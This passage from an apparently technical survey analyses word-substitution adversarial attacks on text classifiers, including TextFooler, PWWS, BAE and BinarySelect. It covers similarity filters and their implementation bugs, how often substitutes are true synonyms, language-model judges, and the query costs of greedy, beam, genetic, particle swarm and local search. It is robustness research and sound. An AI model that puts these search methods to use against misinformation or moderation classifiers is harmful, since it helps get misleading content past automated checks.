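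| Attack | Word-vector limit | Sentence-encoder limit | Part of the text compared | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | None | – | – |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15 words | Original text |
| BERT-Attack | None | At most 0.7, depending on the dataset | Whole text | Original text |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | 15 words | Text before the latest swap |
| CLARE | None | 0.7 | 15 words | Original text |
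| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15 words | Original text |

### How implementation choices change the search space

The limits in the table can't always be compared directly, because papers may report the same limit as different numbers. For TextFooler's sentence encoder, Zhan and colleagues list a threshold of 0.5, TextAttack uses 0.841, and Chiang and Lee give 0.878, but all three are the same rule. TextFooler's code was meant to require an angular similarity of at least 0.5, but it omitted the division by π. The condition became 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which limits the angle θ to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The correct angular similarity at that angle is 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841, and the cosine is 0.878. The error made the filter much stricter, since a threshold of 0.5 with the division included would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees and rejected almost nothing.

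BAE's entry of 0.936 probably has a similar origin, since the same conversion turns the 0.8 in BAE's paper into 1 − 0.2/π, or about 0.936. If so, the entry is an angular similarity and corresponds to a cosine of 0.98, a much stricter threshold than a cosine of 0.8. Yoo and colleagues also use angular similarity for USE, with a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.951.

TextFooler and BAE encode only a window of text, made up of the changed word and the seven words on either side. In a 200-word review, a single swap hardly changes the vector of the whole text, so using a window makes the filter more sensitive. Chiang and Lee confirmed that similarities were much higher when they compared whole texts. But a window also excludes changes made elsewhere, so the filter may never reject a long text whose changes are spread out, even if together they do a lot of damage. TextAttack's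 version of TextFooler also has a setting that skips the check for texts shorter than the window, which would exempt many single-sentence reviews.

Some attacks compare each new text with the original, while others compare it with the text before the latest swap, which allows gradual drift. If each swap may turn the text's vector by up to 0.5 radians, two swaps may turn it by up to 1 radian, which lowers its cosine similarity with the original to 0.54. TextFooler's paper is inconsistent, describing the first comparison in its prose and the second in its pseudocode. TextAttack follows the pseudocode, and Chiang and Lee's table follows the prose.

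An attack can run its filters at every step or only at the end. TextFooler checks similarity at every step, so the search never continues from a forbidden text. Alzantot and colleagues applied their cap on changed words to the final text and counted the attack as a failure if it exceeded the cap. Checking only at the end can waste queries on a search that produces a forbidden text, when an earlier check might have led to a permitted one.

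Genetic and particle swarm attacks keep a population of altered texts. Their crossover step builds a new text, the child, by taking each word from one of two existing texts, the parents. The child can fail a filter that both parents pass. Suppose that a cap allows three changes, one parent has changed words 1 and 2, and the other has changed words 5 and 6. Their child may contain all four changes. Every substitute in the child has already passed the single-word filters, so the child can fail only the filters on the whole text. Yoo and colleagues found that the original genetic and particle swarm attacks did not check the texts produced by crossover, which gave them a larger search space than their stated filters implied. In their own version of the genetic attack, Yoo and colleagues rebuild a failing child up to 20 times and, if it still fails, replace it with one of its parents.

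### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined both the candidates and the filters, using a public collection of adversarial texts that other researchers had made with TextAttack. The collection includes 4,140 AG News items on which PWWS fooled a BERT classifier; PWWS's success rate was 57.25%. PWWS has no filter for meaning or grammar, so these texts show what happens when an attack uses WordNet's synonyms without those checks.

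For each swapped word, an automatic tool chose the WordNet sense of the original word in its sentence. Chiang and Lee then classified the substitute by its relation to the original word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a matched synonym, while "urge" and "advocate" are mismatched because they belong to another sense of the verb. "Recommends" and "recommendation" would count as inflected or derived forms.

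PWWS replaced 5,398 of the 26,600 swapped words (20.2%) with matched synonyms and 20,055 (75.4%) with mismatched ones. About 3.8% of the substitutes were inflected or derived forms. In one mismatch, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", although WordNet lists "cosmos" as a synonym for "world" meaning everything that exists, not the planet. An appendix table divides the same 26,600 words slightly differently, with 16.2% matched, 73.2% mismatched and 6.7% outside all the categories. The shares were similar whether the victim was an LSTM, a convolutional network or RoBERTa.

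For the other sources, Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source of 30 candidates | Matched synonyms | Mismatched synonyms | Antonyms | Inflected or derived forms | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
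| BERT, sentence intact | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted embeddings were the best of the three, but they gave a matched synonym for only about one word in five. Chiang and Lee conclude that most candidates are invalid substitutes.

That conclusion depends on using WordNet as the standard. Chiang and Lee treat every word outside its synonym lists as a probable error, but no human judges rated the "other" words. In one of their published examples, a headline about private rocket builders, BERT's suggestions for "team" included "crew" and "group", which many readers would accept, along with "weekend" and "boat", which they would not. The tool that chose the word senses can also make mistakes, and each one may cause a matched synonym to be counted as mismatched. WordNet can also lead to bad substitutions being counted as good, since a true synonym may not fit the surrounding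 words.

The study also measures synonymy, which is a stricter criterion than validity. TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia". The new text reports a different event, but that swap alone would not move the story to another news category. The figures therefore show that these attacks rarely substitute synonyms, although they are usually called "synonym substitution attacks", but they do not measure what share of the altered texts deserve a new label.

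### What the filters catch

Poor candidates would matter little if the filters removed them. Chiang and Lee also classified the swaps in TextFooler's successful attacks. These swaps had all passed TextFooler's filters, so we can roughly check whether the filters did remove poor candidates. The first row below shows Chiang and Lee's candidate counts as percentages.

| AG News, BERT as victim | Matched | Mismatched | Inflected or derived | Other |
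|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Swaps made by TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |

The two rows are nearly identical, so TextFooler's filters and search together did not increase the share of synonyms. The filters may still have helped, because the search favours substitutes that damage the victim's score and may have undone some of the improvement. TextFooler also draws on 50 neighbours, not 30.

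Chiang and Lee tested three filters separately. For word-vector similarity, they measured how well a threshold separates matched synonyms from each of the other kinds of substitute. If a threshold accepts ten substitutes, and six of them are among the test's eight matched synonyms, the precision is 6/10 and the recall is 6/8. Lowering the threshold raises the recall but usually lowers the precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the results at every threshold. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 if the two kinds of substitute are equally common.

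| Matched synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Mismatched synonyms | 0.627 |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |

The filter therefore removes antonyms and unrelated words well, but it is little better than guessing when it has to separate "commend" from "urge". A part-of-speech filter would not help here, since both are verbs. For inflected and derived forms, the area is below 0.5 because these forms tend to be closer to the original word than its true synonyms are, so raising the threshold removes synonyms first. This may be why Zhan and colleagues found that word-vector filters consistently increased grammar errors.

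Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder by replacing between one and ten words in each AG News text with substitutes of a single kind and measuring the USE similarity in a 15-word window. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and matched synonyms scored no higher than mismatched ones. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or above. CLARE's threshold of 0.7 would accept many such texts, while TextFooler's 0.878 would presumably reject more. No threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones, because their scores overlapped heavily.

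Larger and newer encoders gave much the same result. Two small models trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better, but Chiang and Lee found that the one used in A2T still could not reliably distinguish matched synonyms from mismatched ones. They suggest trying encoders trained to detect small edits, such as DiffCSE.

These results suggest that some attacks use the wrong filter for their candidates. Masked language models propose antonyms, which word-vector similarity detects well but USE does not. Yet BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE have no word-vector filter and rely mainly on USE to preserve meaning. BERT-Attack also removes antonyms with a dictionary, but only in sentiment tasks. TextFooler filters by word vectors, but its counter-fitted candidates contained no antonyms even before filtering.

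To test LanguageTool, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. It reported no errors in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

The weaknesses of the two kinds of filter can reinforce each other. TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler, with LanguageTool added and much stricter similarity thresholds chosen with the help of human ratings. The strict thresholds favour inflected forms, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. In Chiang and Lee's count for BERT on AG News, 43.2% of TFAdjusted's swaps were inflected or derived forms, compared with 5.0% of TextFooler's. One attack turned "world oil market" into "world oil marketed". The share of matched synonyms also rose, but only to 4.3%.

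### Language models as judges

Several recent attacks use a large language model to check whether an altered text keeps the original meaning. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one model writes the altered texts and another rates their similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack rejects texts rated below a threshold and uses the ratings to guide the next attempt. Raising the threshold keeps the texts closer to the original but can lower the success rate, because the number of attempts is limited. *SECA* (2025), which rewrites prompts to make language models give false answers, uses a yes-or-no check of whether two prompts are equivalent and treats coherence as a separate requirement.

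A judge of this kind could address the main failures that Chiang and Lee found, because it can consider a word's sense in its sentence. An attacker could also ask it directly whether the correct label has changed, which no similarity score measures. The obstacle is the number of calls to the language model. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review, of which about 215 ranked the words and the other 900 or so tested texts that had passed the filters. Judging at every step would take at least 900 calls per review. Running ordinary filters first and judging only the texts that fool the victim would take fewer. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o only after the attack, to rate the finished texts for preserved meaning and fluency, so it does not change the search space.

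Judges can also rate damaged text too highly. *YESciEval* (2025) used Llama 8B, a small language model, to grade answers to scientific questions. Its grades for ordinary answers generally agreed with human judgement, but it scored deliberately degraded answers too highly and sometimes used criteria it had not been given. Larger models may do better, and grading answers differs from comparing two versions of a sentence. But an attack that tries hundreds of texts against a judge will tend to find those it wrongly accepts, just as TFAdjusted found verb errors that LanguageTool missed. Chiang and Lee's advice to test filters on the abnormal texts that attacks produce therefore applies to language models too.

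## Word ranking, greedy search and beam search

Greedy search, beam search and ranked search all build an altered text one substitution at a time, using the victim's scores to choose each step. They differ in how many texts they try on the victim before committing to a substitution.

### The algorithms

Greedy search considers every position in the text before each change:

1. Query the victim with every permitted text that adds one substitution to the current text.
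2. Keep the text with the lowest probability for the true label.
3. Stop if the victim mislabels it. Otherwise return to step 1, without altering the same word twice.

The attack fails when no unchanged word has a permitted substitute. Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by carrying several texts forward:

1. Start with a beam that contains only the original text.
2. Query the victim with every permitted text that adds one substitution to any text in the beam.
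3. Stop if one of them fools the victim. Otherwise keep the b texts with the lowest probability for the true label as the new beam, and return to step 2.

The number b is the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

Ranked greedy search decides in advance which words to change first:

1. Measure each word's importance, usually with one query per word.
2. Sort the words from most to least important.
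3. Take the next word, query the victim with each of its substitutes in the current text, and keep the best one.
4. Stop if the victim mislabels the text. Otherwise return to step 3.

TextFooler is a ranked greedy search with two refinements. If several substitutes for a word flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, as measured by the sentence encoder. If no substitute lowers the probability of the true label, it leaves the word unchanged. The pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues lacks the second rule, so it makes the best available swap even when that raises the probability of the true label.

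### Ranking rules

TextFooler ranks words by deletion. The importance of word wᵢ is the resulting drop in the probability of the true label y:

I(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label to z, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the probability of z to the word's score. This can change the order only when there are three or more labels. With two labels, it doubles the scores of words that already had the largest drops. TextFooler filters out stop words after the ranking, so it uses queries to test deletions of words such as "the" and then discards the results. Filtering out stop words first would give the same order with fewer queries.

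Another rule replaces the word with an "unknown" token, the entry that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary:

I(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x with wᵢ replaced by "unknown").

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced this rule in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the most important words. They wanted to measure the effect of changing a word without choosing among its many possible replacements. Using the same token at every position makes the scores comparable.

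Both rules measure how much the classifier relies on a word, but an important word may have no damaging substitute. PWWS, the WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues, therefore takes the substitutes into account. It first finds the substitute for each word that lowers the probability of the true label most, and records that drop as ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the drop after replacing the word with "unknown". The ranking score is

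Hᵢ = [exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)] × ΔPᵢ.

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are often nearly equal because saliencies are differences between probabilities. For example, a word with a saliency of 0.30 gets only exp(0.20) ≈ 1.22 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.10. The order therefore depends mostly on ΔPᵢ. Using ΔPᵢ seems to help. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS changed 3.8% of words, while an attack that ranked words by saliency alone changed 14.4%.

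PWWS then inserts the chosen substitutes in order of Hᵢ until the label changes. Unlike TextFooler, it chooses each substitute by testing it in the original text, so the choice doesn't take earlier changes into account. Yoo and colleagues use only the ranking rule from PWWS. Their version queries the substitutes again in the current text, which includes any earlier changes.

### Query costs

Suppose that a text has W words with T permitted substitutes each, and leave out the query for the original text. Ranked greedy search needs W queries for the ranking and at most T for each word, so its total is at most

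W + W·T,

which is of order W·T. PWWS has the same order, but it makes nearly all these queries before its first change, while TextFooler can stop after a few words.

Greedy search queries W·T texts in the first round, (W − 1)·T in the second, and so on. If it has to change every word, the total is

T × [W + (W − 1) + … + 1] = T·W·(W + 1) / 2,

which is of order W²·T. Beam search also starts with W·T queries, but in each later round it extends up to b texts. Its total is at most

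W·T + b·T·W·(W − 1) / 2,

which is of order b·W²·T.

An attack that succeeds early costs much less than these maximums. The next table assumes five substitutes per word and success after three changes.

| Method | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy search | 35 | 215 |
| PWWS | 123 | 1,203 |
| Greedy search | 285 | 2,985 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 1,580 | 16,880 |

TextFooler's measured query counts fit the linear formula fairly well. Against BERT, it averaged between five and eight queries per word on each of five classification datasets, whose average text lengths range from 20 to 885 words.

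Ranking is not worthwhile if there are very few substitutes. It takes W queries whatever the value of T, so if T is below 1, trying every single-word substitution takes fewer queries than ranking the words. Strict filters can push T this low. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, calculated that a word in the counter-fitted embeddings has on average only 0.72 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With that threshold, Yoo and colleagues measured an average of 7 queries for greedy search on SNLI and 22 for ranked search.

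### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives "A moving and clever film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The attacker may replace "moving" with "shifting" or "touching", and "clever" with "crafty" or "smart". The attack succeeds if the probability falls below 0.50.

| | "clever" | "crafty" | "smart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moving" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| "shifting" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
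| "touching" | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Deleting "moving" gives a score of 0.60 and deleting "clever" gives 0.80, so ranked search starts with "moving". It tries both substitutes and keeps "shifting", which has the lower score of the two, 0.70. With "shifting" in place, it tries "crafty" and "smart" for "clever" and reaches 0.60. No other word has substitutes, so the attack fails.

Greedy search tries all four single swaps, also keeps "shifting", and ends at the same 0.60. A beam of width 2 keeps "shifting" and "touching" after the first round. In the second round, it extends each with "crafty" and "smart" and finds "A touching and crafty film" at 0.40.

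| Method | Queries after the original text | Lowest probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy search | 2 deletions + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0.60 | Fails |
| Greedy search | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.60 | Fails |
| Beam search, b = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.40 | Succeeds |
| Trying everything | 8 | 0.40 | Succeeds |

These counts assume that each method finishes a round before choosing, and that the ranking skips words without substitutes. TextFooler would delete each of the five words in turn and use 9 queries. The example is too small to show savings over trying every combination, because the beam search queries all eight altered texts.

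The greedy methods fail because "touching" scores worse than "shifting" until "crafty" is also substituted. Starting with the less important word would have worked here, because the search would have chosen "crafty" at 0.80 and then "touching" at 0.40. Both greedy methods would also have chosen "touching" and succeeded if a better filter had removed "shifting", which is a synonym for the wrong sense of "moving". A smaller candidate set can therefore occasionally make a greedy attack stronger. Methods that can replace an earlier substitute can also recover from choosing "shifting".

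Lei and colleagues studied when greedy search is reliable. They proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. But greedy search has a guarantee if substitutions bring diminishing returns. Let g(S) be the highest probability of the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The condition, known as submodularity, is that for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any word w outside B,

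g(A ∪ {w}) − g(A) ≥ g(B ∪ {w}) − g(B).

Greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of changes. The example breaks this condition because allowing changes to "clever" raises g by 0.10 if "moving" must stay the same, but by 0.30 if "moving" may change too.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for a simplified convolutional network and for a recurrent network with a one-dimensional hidden state, both much simpler than BERT. The guarantee also assumes that the search re-evaluates its earlier substitutes whenever it adds a word, which ordinary greedy search does not do. Even if the guarantee applied, the attack could still fail. For example, if the best possible value were 0.60, the search would be guaranteed to reach only 0.38, which is too low to flip the label.

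### Beams with a ranking

An attacker can combine a beam with a word ranking. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) goes through the words in order of importance and keeps the best ten texts after each word. It chooses these from both the previous texts and the new ones, so the search can leave a word unchanged if none of its substitutes helps. Following a fixed order reduces the number of queries to at most about W + b·W·T.

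On MR, BeamAttack averaged 650 queries, compared with 114 for TextFooler and 5,125 for a particle swarm attack. The beam accounts for only part of the difference from TextFooler, because BeamAttack also has more texts to try: it draws candidates from both word embeddings and BERT.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, extended the method so that it can also delete words. Their search continues until it has found a set number of texts that fool the victim classifier, then picks the one most similar to the original. They also tested ranking words with LIME, which queries the classifier on many randomly altered versions of the text and fits a simple linear model to the outputs to estimate each word's influence. LIME improved the results on some tasks but needed many more queries, even after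 they reduced the number of altered versions from 5,000 to 500.

### BinarySelect

In the table of query counts, ranked greedy search uses 200 of its 215 queries to rank the words of the longer text. An attacker could avoid most of these queries by testing words in groups. *TextBugger* (2018) partly does this by finding the important sentences first and then the important words within them.

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, adapted binary search to the task. BinarySelect splits the text in two and queries the victim with each half removed. It then splits the half whose removal lowers the probability of the true label more, and continues until a single word is left. Each split takes two queries, so the first word costs about

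2 × log₂ W.

For a 215-word review, this is about 15.5 queries, and Ghosh and Rusert measured an average of 17.2 on IMDB. To find the next word, BinarySelect returns to the most promising segment it has not fully explored. It stores all earlier scores in a tree to avoid repeating queries. Finding ten words took 57 queries on IMDB, compared with 231 for ranking every word by deletion, but on the shorter AG News texts the figures were 36 and 40. If the attack has to score every word, BinarySelect needs about 2·W queries, twice as many as ordinary ranking.

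BinarySelect often misses the word that ordinary ranking puts first. In a test with 1,000 texts from each dataset, that word was absent from BinarySelect's first ten words in 255 AG News texts and 583 IMDB reviews. One likely reason is that removing a segment combines the effects of all its words. If a segment contains one strongly positive and one strongly negative word, removing both may barely change the score.

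Ghosh and Rusert then used each selection method in an attack that replaces up to 15 words with WordNet synonyms. The table gives the results against BERT, with success rates calculated from the reported accuracies. The last two columns give the average number of queries divided by the success rate, which is the number of queries needed for each text that fools BERT.

| Dataset | Success: ranking | Success: BinarySelect | Queries: ranking | Queries: BinarySelect | Per success: ranking | Per success: BinarySelect |
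|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.6% | 47.1% | 222 | 150 | 422 | 318 |
| IMDB | 44.4% | 28.5% | 317 | 173 | 713 | 607 |
| AG News | 37.1% | 35.3% | 125 | 127 | 336 | 359 |

BinarySelect worked best on Yelp, where it used 32% fewer queries with a fairly small loss of success. On IMDB it used 45% fewer queries, but the number of successful attacks fell by more than a third, so queries per successful attack fell by only 15%. On AG News it did not reduce the number of queries.

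The limit of 15 changes also favours BinarySelect. When Ghosh and Rusert removed the limit in attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, BinarySelect averaged 526 queries on IMDB and ordinary ranking averaged 407. They calculated that using BinarySelect only when at most 30 words needed changing, and ordinary ranking otherwise, could reduce the average to 341. But an attacker doesn't know this number of words in advance, and using the victim's initial confidence to predict it gave no saving over ordinary ranking.

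### Hybrid and dynamic selection

In September 2025, Belde and colleagues proposed several ways of combining splitting with ordinary ranking. Their basic method splits the text into N segments instead of two. Hybrid Select stops splitting when a segment contains at most 10% of the text's words, then tests those words one at a time. In a 200-word text with N = 3, it uses nine queries to reach a segment of seven or eight words, then one query per word, for a total of about 17 to find the first word. This is slightly more than BinarySelect needs, so any saving in queries must come later, perhaps from choosing better words.

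The sentence-level version removes one sentence at a time to find the most influential one, then searches within it, which avoids splitting sentences. Dynamic Select chooses N based on the length of the text. The attacker has to find the best N for each range of lengths by running trial attacks on a validation set, and the averages below exclude those queries. A combined version uses Dynamic Select to choose N for Hybrid Select.

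The table gives results on IMDB with no limit on the number of changed words, counting queries for successful attacks only.

| Selection method | DistilBERT: success | DistilBERT: queries | Llama 3: success | Llama 3: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 99% | 425 | 98% | 430 |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 98% | 547 |
| Splitting in three | 98% | 461 | 100% | 492 |
| Hybrid, N = 3 | 98% | 392 | 100% | 427 |
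| Sentence-level hybrid, N = 3 | 98% | 362 | 97% | 454 |
| Dynamic | 98% | 456 | 98% | 497 |
| Dynamic with hybrid | 99% | 395 | 98% | 415 |

Belde and colleagues mainly claim a reduction of about 26% in queries, which they illustrate with the drop from 484 to 362 against DistilBERT. Those figures compare BinarySelect with the sentence-level hybrid, but BinarySelect used more queries than ordinary ranking in this case. The hybrid used 15% fewer queries than ordinary ranking. Against Llama 3, the best method reduced queries by only 3%, and the sentence-level hybrid used more queries than ordinary ranking.

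The savings also vary between datasets. On single review sentences with DistilBERT as the victim, Hybrid Select reduced the average from 50 queries to 38. On Yelp with GPT-2, an older language model, none of the new methods used fewer queries than ordinary ranking, which needed 355. The choice of N can also determine whether there is any saving. Against DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, the sentence-level hybrid averaged 403 queries on Yelp with N = 2 and 639 with N = 6, while ordinary ranking used 462.

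Most of the changes in success rate are small, but the claim that the new methods keep attacks equally effective has exceptions. On IMDB, ordinary ranking succeeded on 90% of texts against GPT-2 and 98% against GPT-Neo, a similar open model, while the combined dynamic and hybrid method succeeded on 69% and 73%. Against T5, another language model, ordinary ranking succeeded on 74% of Yelp reviews and the new methods on 68% to 72%.

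Using fewer queries can also mean changing more words. PWWS averaged 1,498 queries on IMDB against DistilBERT, about four times as many as the sentence-level hybrid, but changed only 5% of the words, compared with the hybrid's 9%. PWWS tests every substitute before making its first change, so it can start with the most damaging ones. The hybrid looks up substitutes only for words it has already selected.

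## Genetic, particle swarm and local search

Greedy search and beam search never revise a substitution. Genetic and particle swarm search keep dozens of altered texts and mix them, so they can keep a substitution that scored poorly at first or lose one that scored well. Local search keeps a single text but can undo or replace any of its substitutions.

### The genetic algorithm

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered texts for at most 20 generations. A text's fitness is the probability that the victim classifier assigns to the label the attacker wants.

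1. Apply the Perturb subroutine to the original text 60 times to create the first generation.
2. Find the fittest text. Stop if the victim gives it the wanted label.
3. Copy the fittest text into the next generation unchanged.
4. Fill each of the other 59 places with a child of two parents. Draw each parent with a probability proportional to its fitness, then take every word of the child from one parent or the other with equal probability. This is crossover.
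5. Apply Perturb to each child. This is mutation. Return to step 2.

Perturb picks one word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and replaces it with whichever of up to four neighbours raises the fitness most. Mutation here is greedy in its choice of replacement, whereas in many genetic algorithms it is purely random.

If two parents have a and b changed words, their child inherits (a + b) / 2 changes on average, so crossover alone does not increase the average number of changes. Perturb then adds at most one. Apart from the effect of selection, the number of changed words therefore tends to grow by about one per generation, and roughly twenty generations are enough to reach the attack's cap of 20 changed words in a 100-word review.

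The film example from the previous section shows why a population helps. Perturb keeps only the best substitute for a word, so the first generation contains only two different texts, one with "shifting" and one with "crafty". Combining them gives "A shifting and crafty film", which fails at 0.60. But if Perturb changes "moving" in a child that contains only "crafty", "touching" scores better than "shifting", and the label flips. If the first generation divides evenly between the two texts, about one child in seven succeeds this way, so at least one of the 59 children will almost certainly succeed. But the method wastes queries on such a small problem. Unless the attacker stores earlier answers, the first generation takes 120 queries, although the search space contains only eight altered texts.

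Yoo and colleagues give the number of queries as of order g·p·T, for g generations, a population of p and T substitutes per word. With 20 generations, a population of 60 and at most four substitutes per word, the limit is about 4,800 queries. The formula does not include text length because each mutation tests only one word.

Alzantot and colleagues compared the algorithm with a baseline that applies Perturb repeatedly to one text. On IMDB, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words, while the baseline succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. On SNLI, the baseline never succeeded within the cap on changed words. These results are weak evidence for crossover itself, because the genetic algorithm also tests many more texts, and the paper does not report query counts. The baseline is also weaker than ordinary greedy search, since it picks the words to replace at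 random.

### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm optimisation dates from 1995 and takes its inspiration from flocks of birds. It moves a set of points, called particles, through a continuous space. Each particle has a position x and a velocity v, and the algorithm updates every coordinate d by

v_d ← ω·v_d + c₁r₁·(p_d − x_d) + c₂r₂·(g_d − x_d),

x_d ← x_d + v_d.

Here p is the best position this particle has visited, and g is the best position any particle has visited. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the particle is pulled towards p and g, respectively, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity remains.

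Nobody can subtract one word from another, so Zang and colleagues adapted a discrete version. A position is now a text, and each coordinate is a word in it. The velocity v_d controls the probability that word d changes. The update becomes

v_d ← ω·v_d + (1 − ω)·[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)],

where I(a, b) is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The attack uses 60 particles and at most 20 rounds, as in the genetic algorithm:

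1. Make 60 altered texts with one random substitution each, and give every word a random velocity between −1 and 1.
2. Query the victim with each text. Stop if one receives the wanted label. Otherwise, record each particle's best text so far and the best text of the whole swarm.
3. Update the velocities.
4. With probability P_i, move the particle towards its own best text. Each word then changes to the corresponding word of that text with probability sigmoid(v_d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v_d)).
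5. With probability P_g, move the particle towards the swarm's best text in the same way.
6. With probability P_m, mutate the text by substituting one word. Return to step 2.

With the settings that Zang and colleagues chose, the inertia weight and the two movement probabilities in round t are

ω = P_i = 0.8 − 0.03·t and P_g = 0.2 + 0.03·t.

Early on, particles mostly search around their own best texts, and later they gather around the swarm's best. The mutation probability depends on the modification rate:

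P_m = max(0, 1 − 2 × changed words / all words).

A 17-word sentence with two changed words has a 76% chance of mutating, and one with four changed words has a 53% chance. Mutation stops once half the words have changed. The rule makes heavy modification less likely but does not enforce the 25% cap, which Zang and colleagues apply to the finished texts.

Suppose that in round 5 a particle's current and best text is "A touching and clever film", and the swarm's best text is "A shifting and clever film". The particle's second word matches its own best text but not the swarm's, so the two I terms cancel. If the old velocity was 0.40, the new one is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, and its sigmoid is 0.56. The probability of a move towards the swarm's best is 0.35, so "touching" becomes "shifting" with a probability of about 0.35 × 0.56 = 0.20.

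The sign of I has the odd effect of making a particle less likely to adopt words from the two best texts in positions where it differs from both, because velocity tends to fall there. Velocity rises where the particle's word already matches both texts, but copying an identical word changes nothing.

TextAttack's version reverses the sign of I. It also passes the particle and the best text to the movement function in swapped order, which a user on GitHub asked about, so the function starts from the best text and copies words from the particle. The two reversals cancel out because 1 − sigmoid(−v) = sigmoid(v). If the rest of the code follows the paper, words therefore move as the printed formula implies, despite the apparent correction to the sign. The maximum velocity is 1 in the paper, which limits probabilities to between 0.27 and 0.73, and 3 in the code, which allows between 0.047 and 0.953.

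Mutation takes the most queries. TextAttack's version queries the victim with every permitted single change to the text, finds the best substitute at each position, and picks one position at random with probability proportional to its improvement. The code includes the comment "very slow" for this step. One mutation of a text with W words and T substitutes per word needs up to W·T queries, so Yoo and colleagues estimate that the whole search takes on the order of g·p·W·T queries for p particles over g rounds. For a 17-word sentence with 11 substitutes per word, one mutation takes 187 queries, and 60 particles over 20 rounds could take 224,400, though most attacks end long before that.

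Zang and colleagues found the swarm more effective than the genetic algorithm. With WordNet candidates, it had the higher success rate for all six combinations of dataset and victim model, by 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Their results for other candidates are harder to interpret. The table gives the same six success rates for the genetic algorithm with HowNet as for the swarm with word embeddings, so one row is probably a copying error. The swarm also did better than the genetic algorithm when they reduced the population or the number of rounds. But they compared the two by rounds instead of queries, and a round of the swarm can use many times more queries than a generation of the genetic algorithm.

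TextAttack also includes a later variant called LEAP. It draws some starting velocities from a Lévy distribution, which gives mostly small values and a few very large ones. It sets the inertia weight separately for each particle and rescales the movement probabilities so that a move changes about one word on average. Its mutation always makes the best single change available, so each mutation is a full step of greedy search.

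### Local search

Liu and colleagues use a simpler method that involves no random choices and has no settings to tune:

1. Start with the original text.
2. Query the victim with every permitted text that differs from the current one in a single word. The change may substitute an unchanged word (an insertion), restore an original word (a deletion) or replace one substitute with another (an exchange).
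3. Stop if one of these texts fools the victim.
4. Otherwise, move to the best of them if it improves on the current text, and return to step 2. If none does, the attack has failed.

In the film example, local search first reaches "A shifting and crafty film", where the true label has probability 0.60 and greedy search has no moves left. An exchange then replaces "shifting" with "touching", which lowers that probability to 0.40 and flips the prediction.

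If every word has T substitutes, each round of local search takes W·T queries, because each position has T options besides its current word. A round of greedy search takes (W − s)·T queries once s words have changed, so revising earlier choices adds s·T queries to a round. Many of these repeat earlier queries. In the film example, local search makes 12 queries, but an attacker who stored the answers would need only 7.

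Liu and colleagues also limit the total number of queries by requiring each step to raise f, the victim's score for wrong labels, by at least a small amount ε. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the search takes at most 1/ε steps and on the order of W·T/ε queries. Their formal algorithm also allows an exchange to remove a substitute at one position and add one at another. This would change two words at once and need more queries than this count includes, but their worked example covers only exchanges at the same position.

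The search ends at a local optimum, a text that no permitted single change improves. There may still be a better text that requires two changes at once. Simulated annealing, which the ATGSL attack uses, can sometimes reach such a text.

### Choosing a set of substitutions

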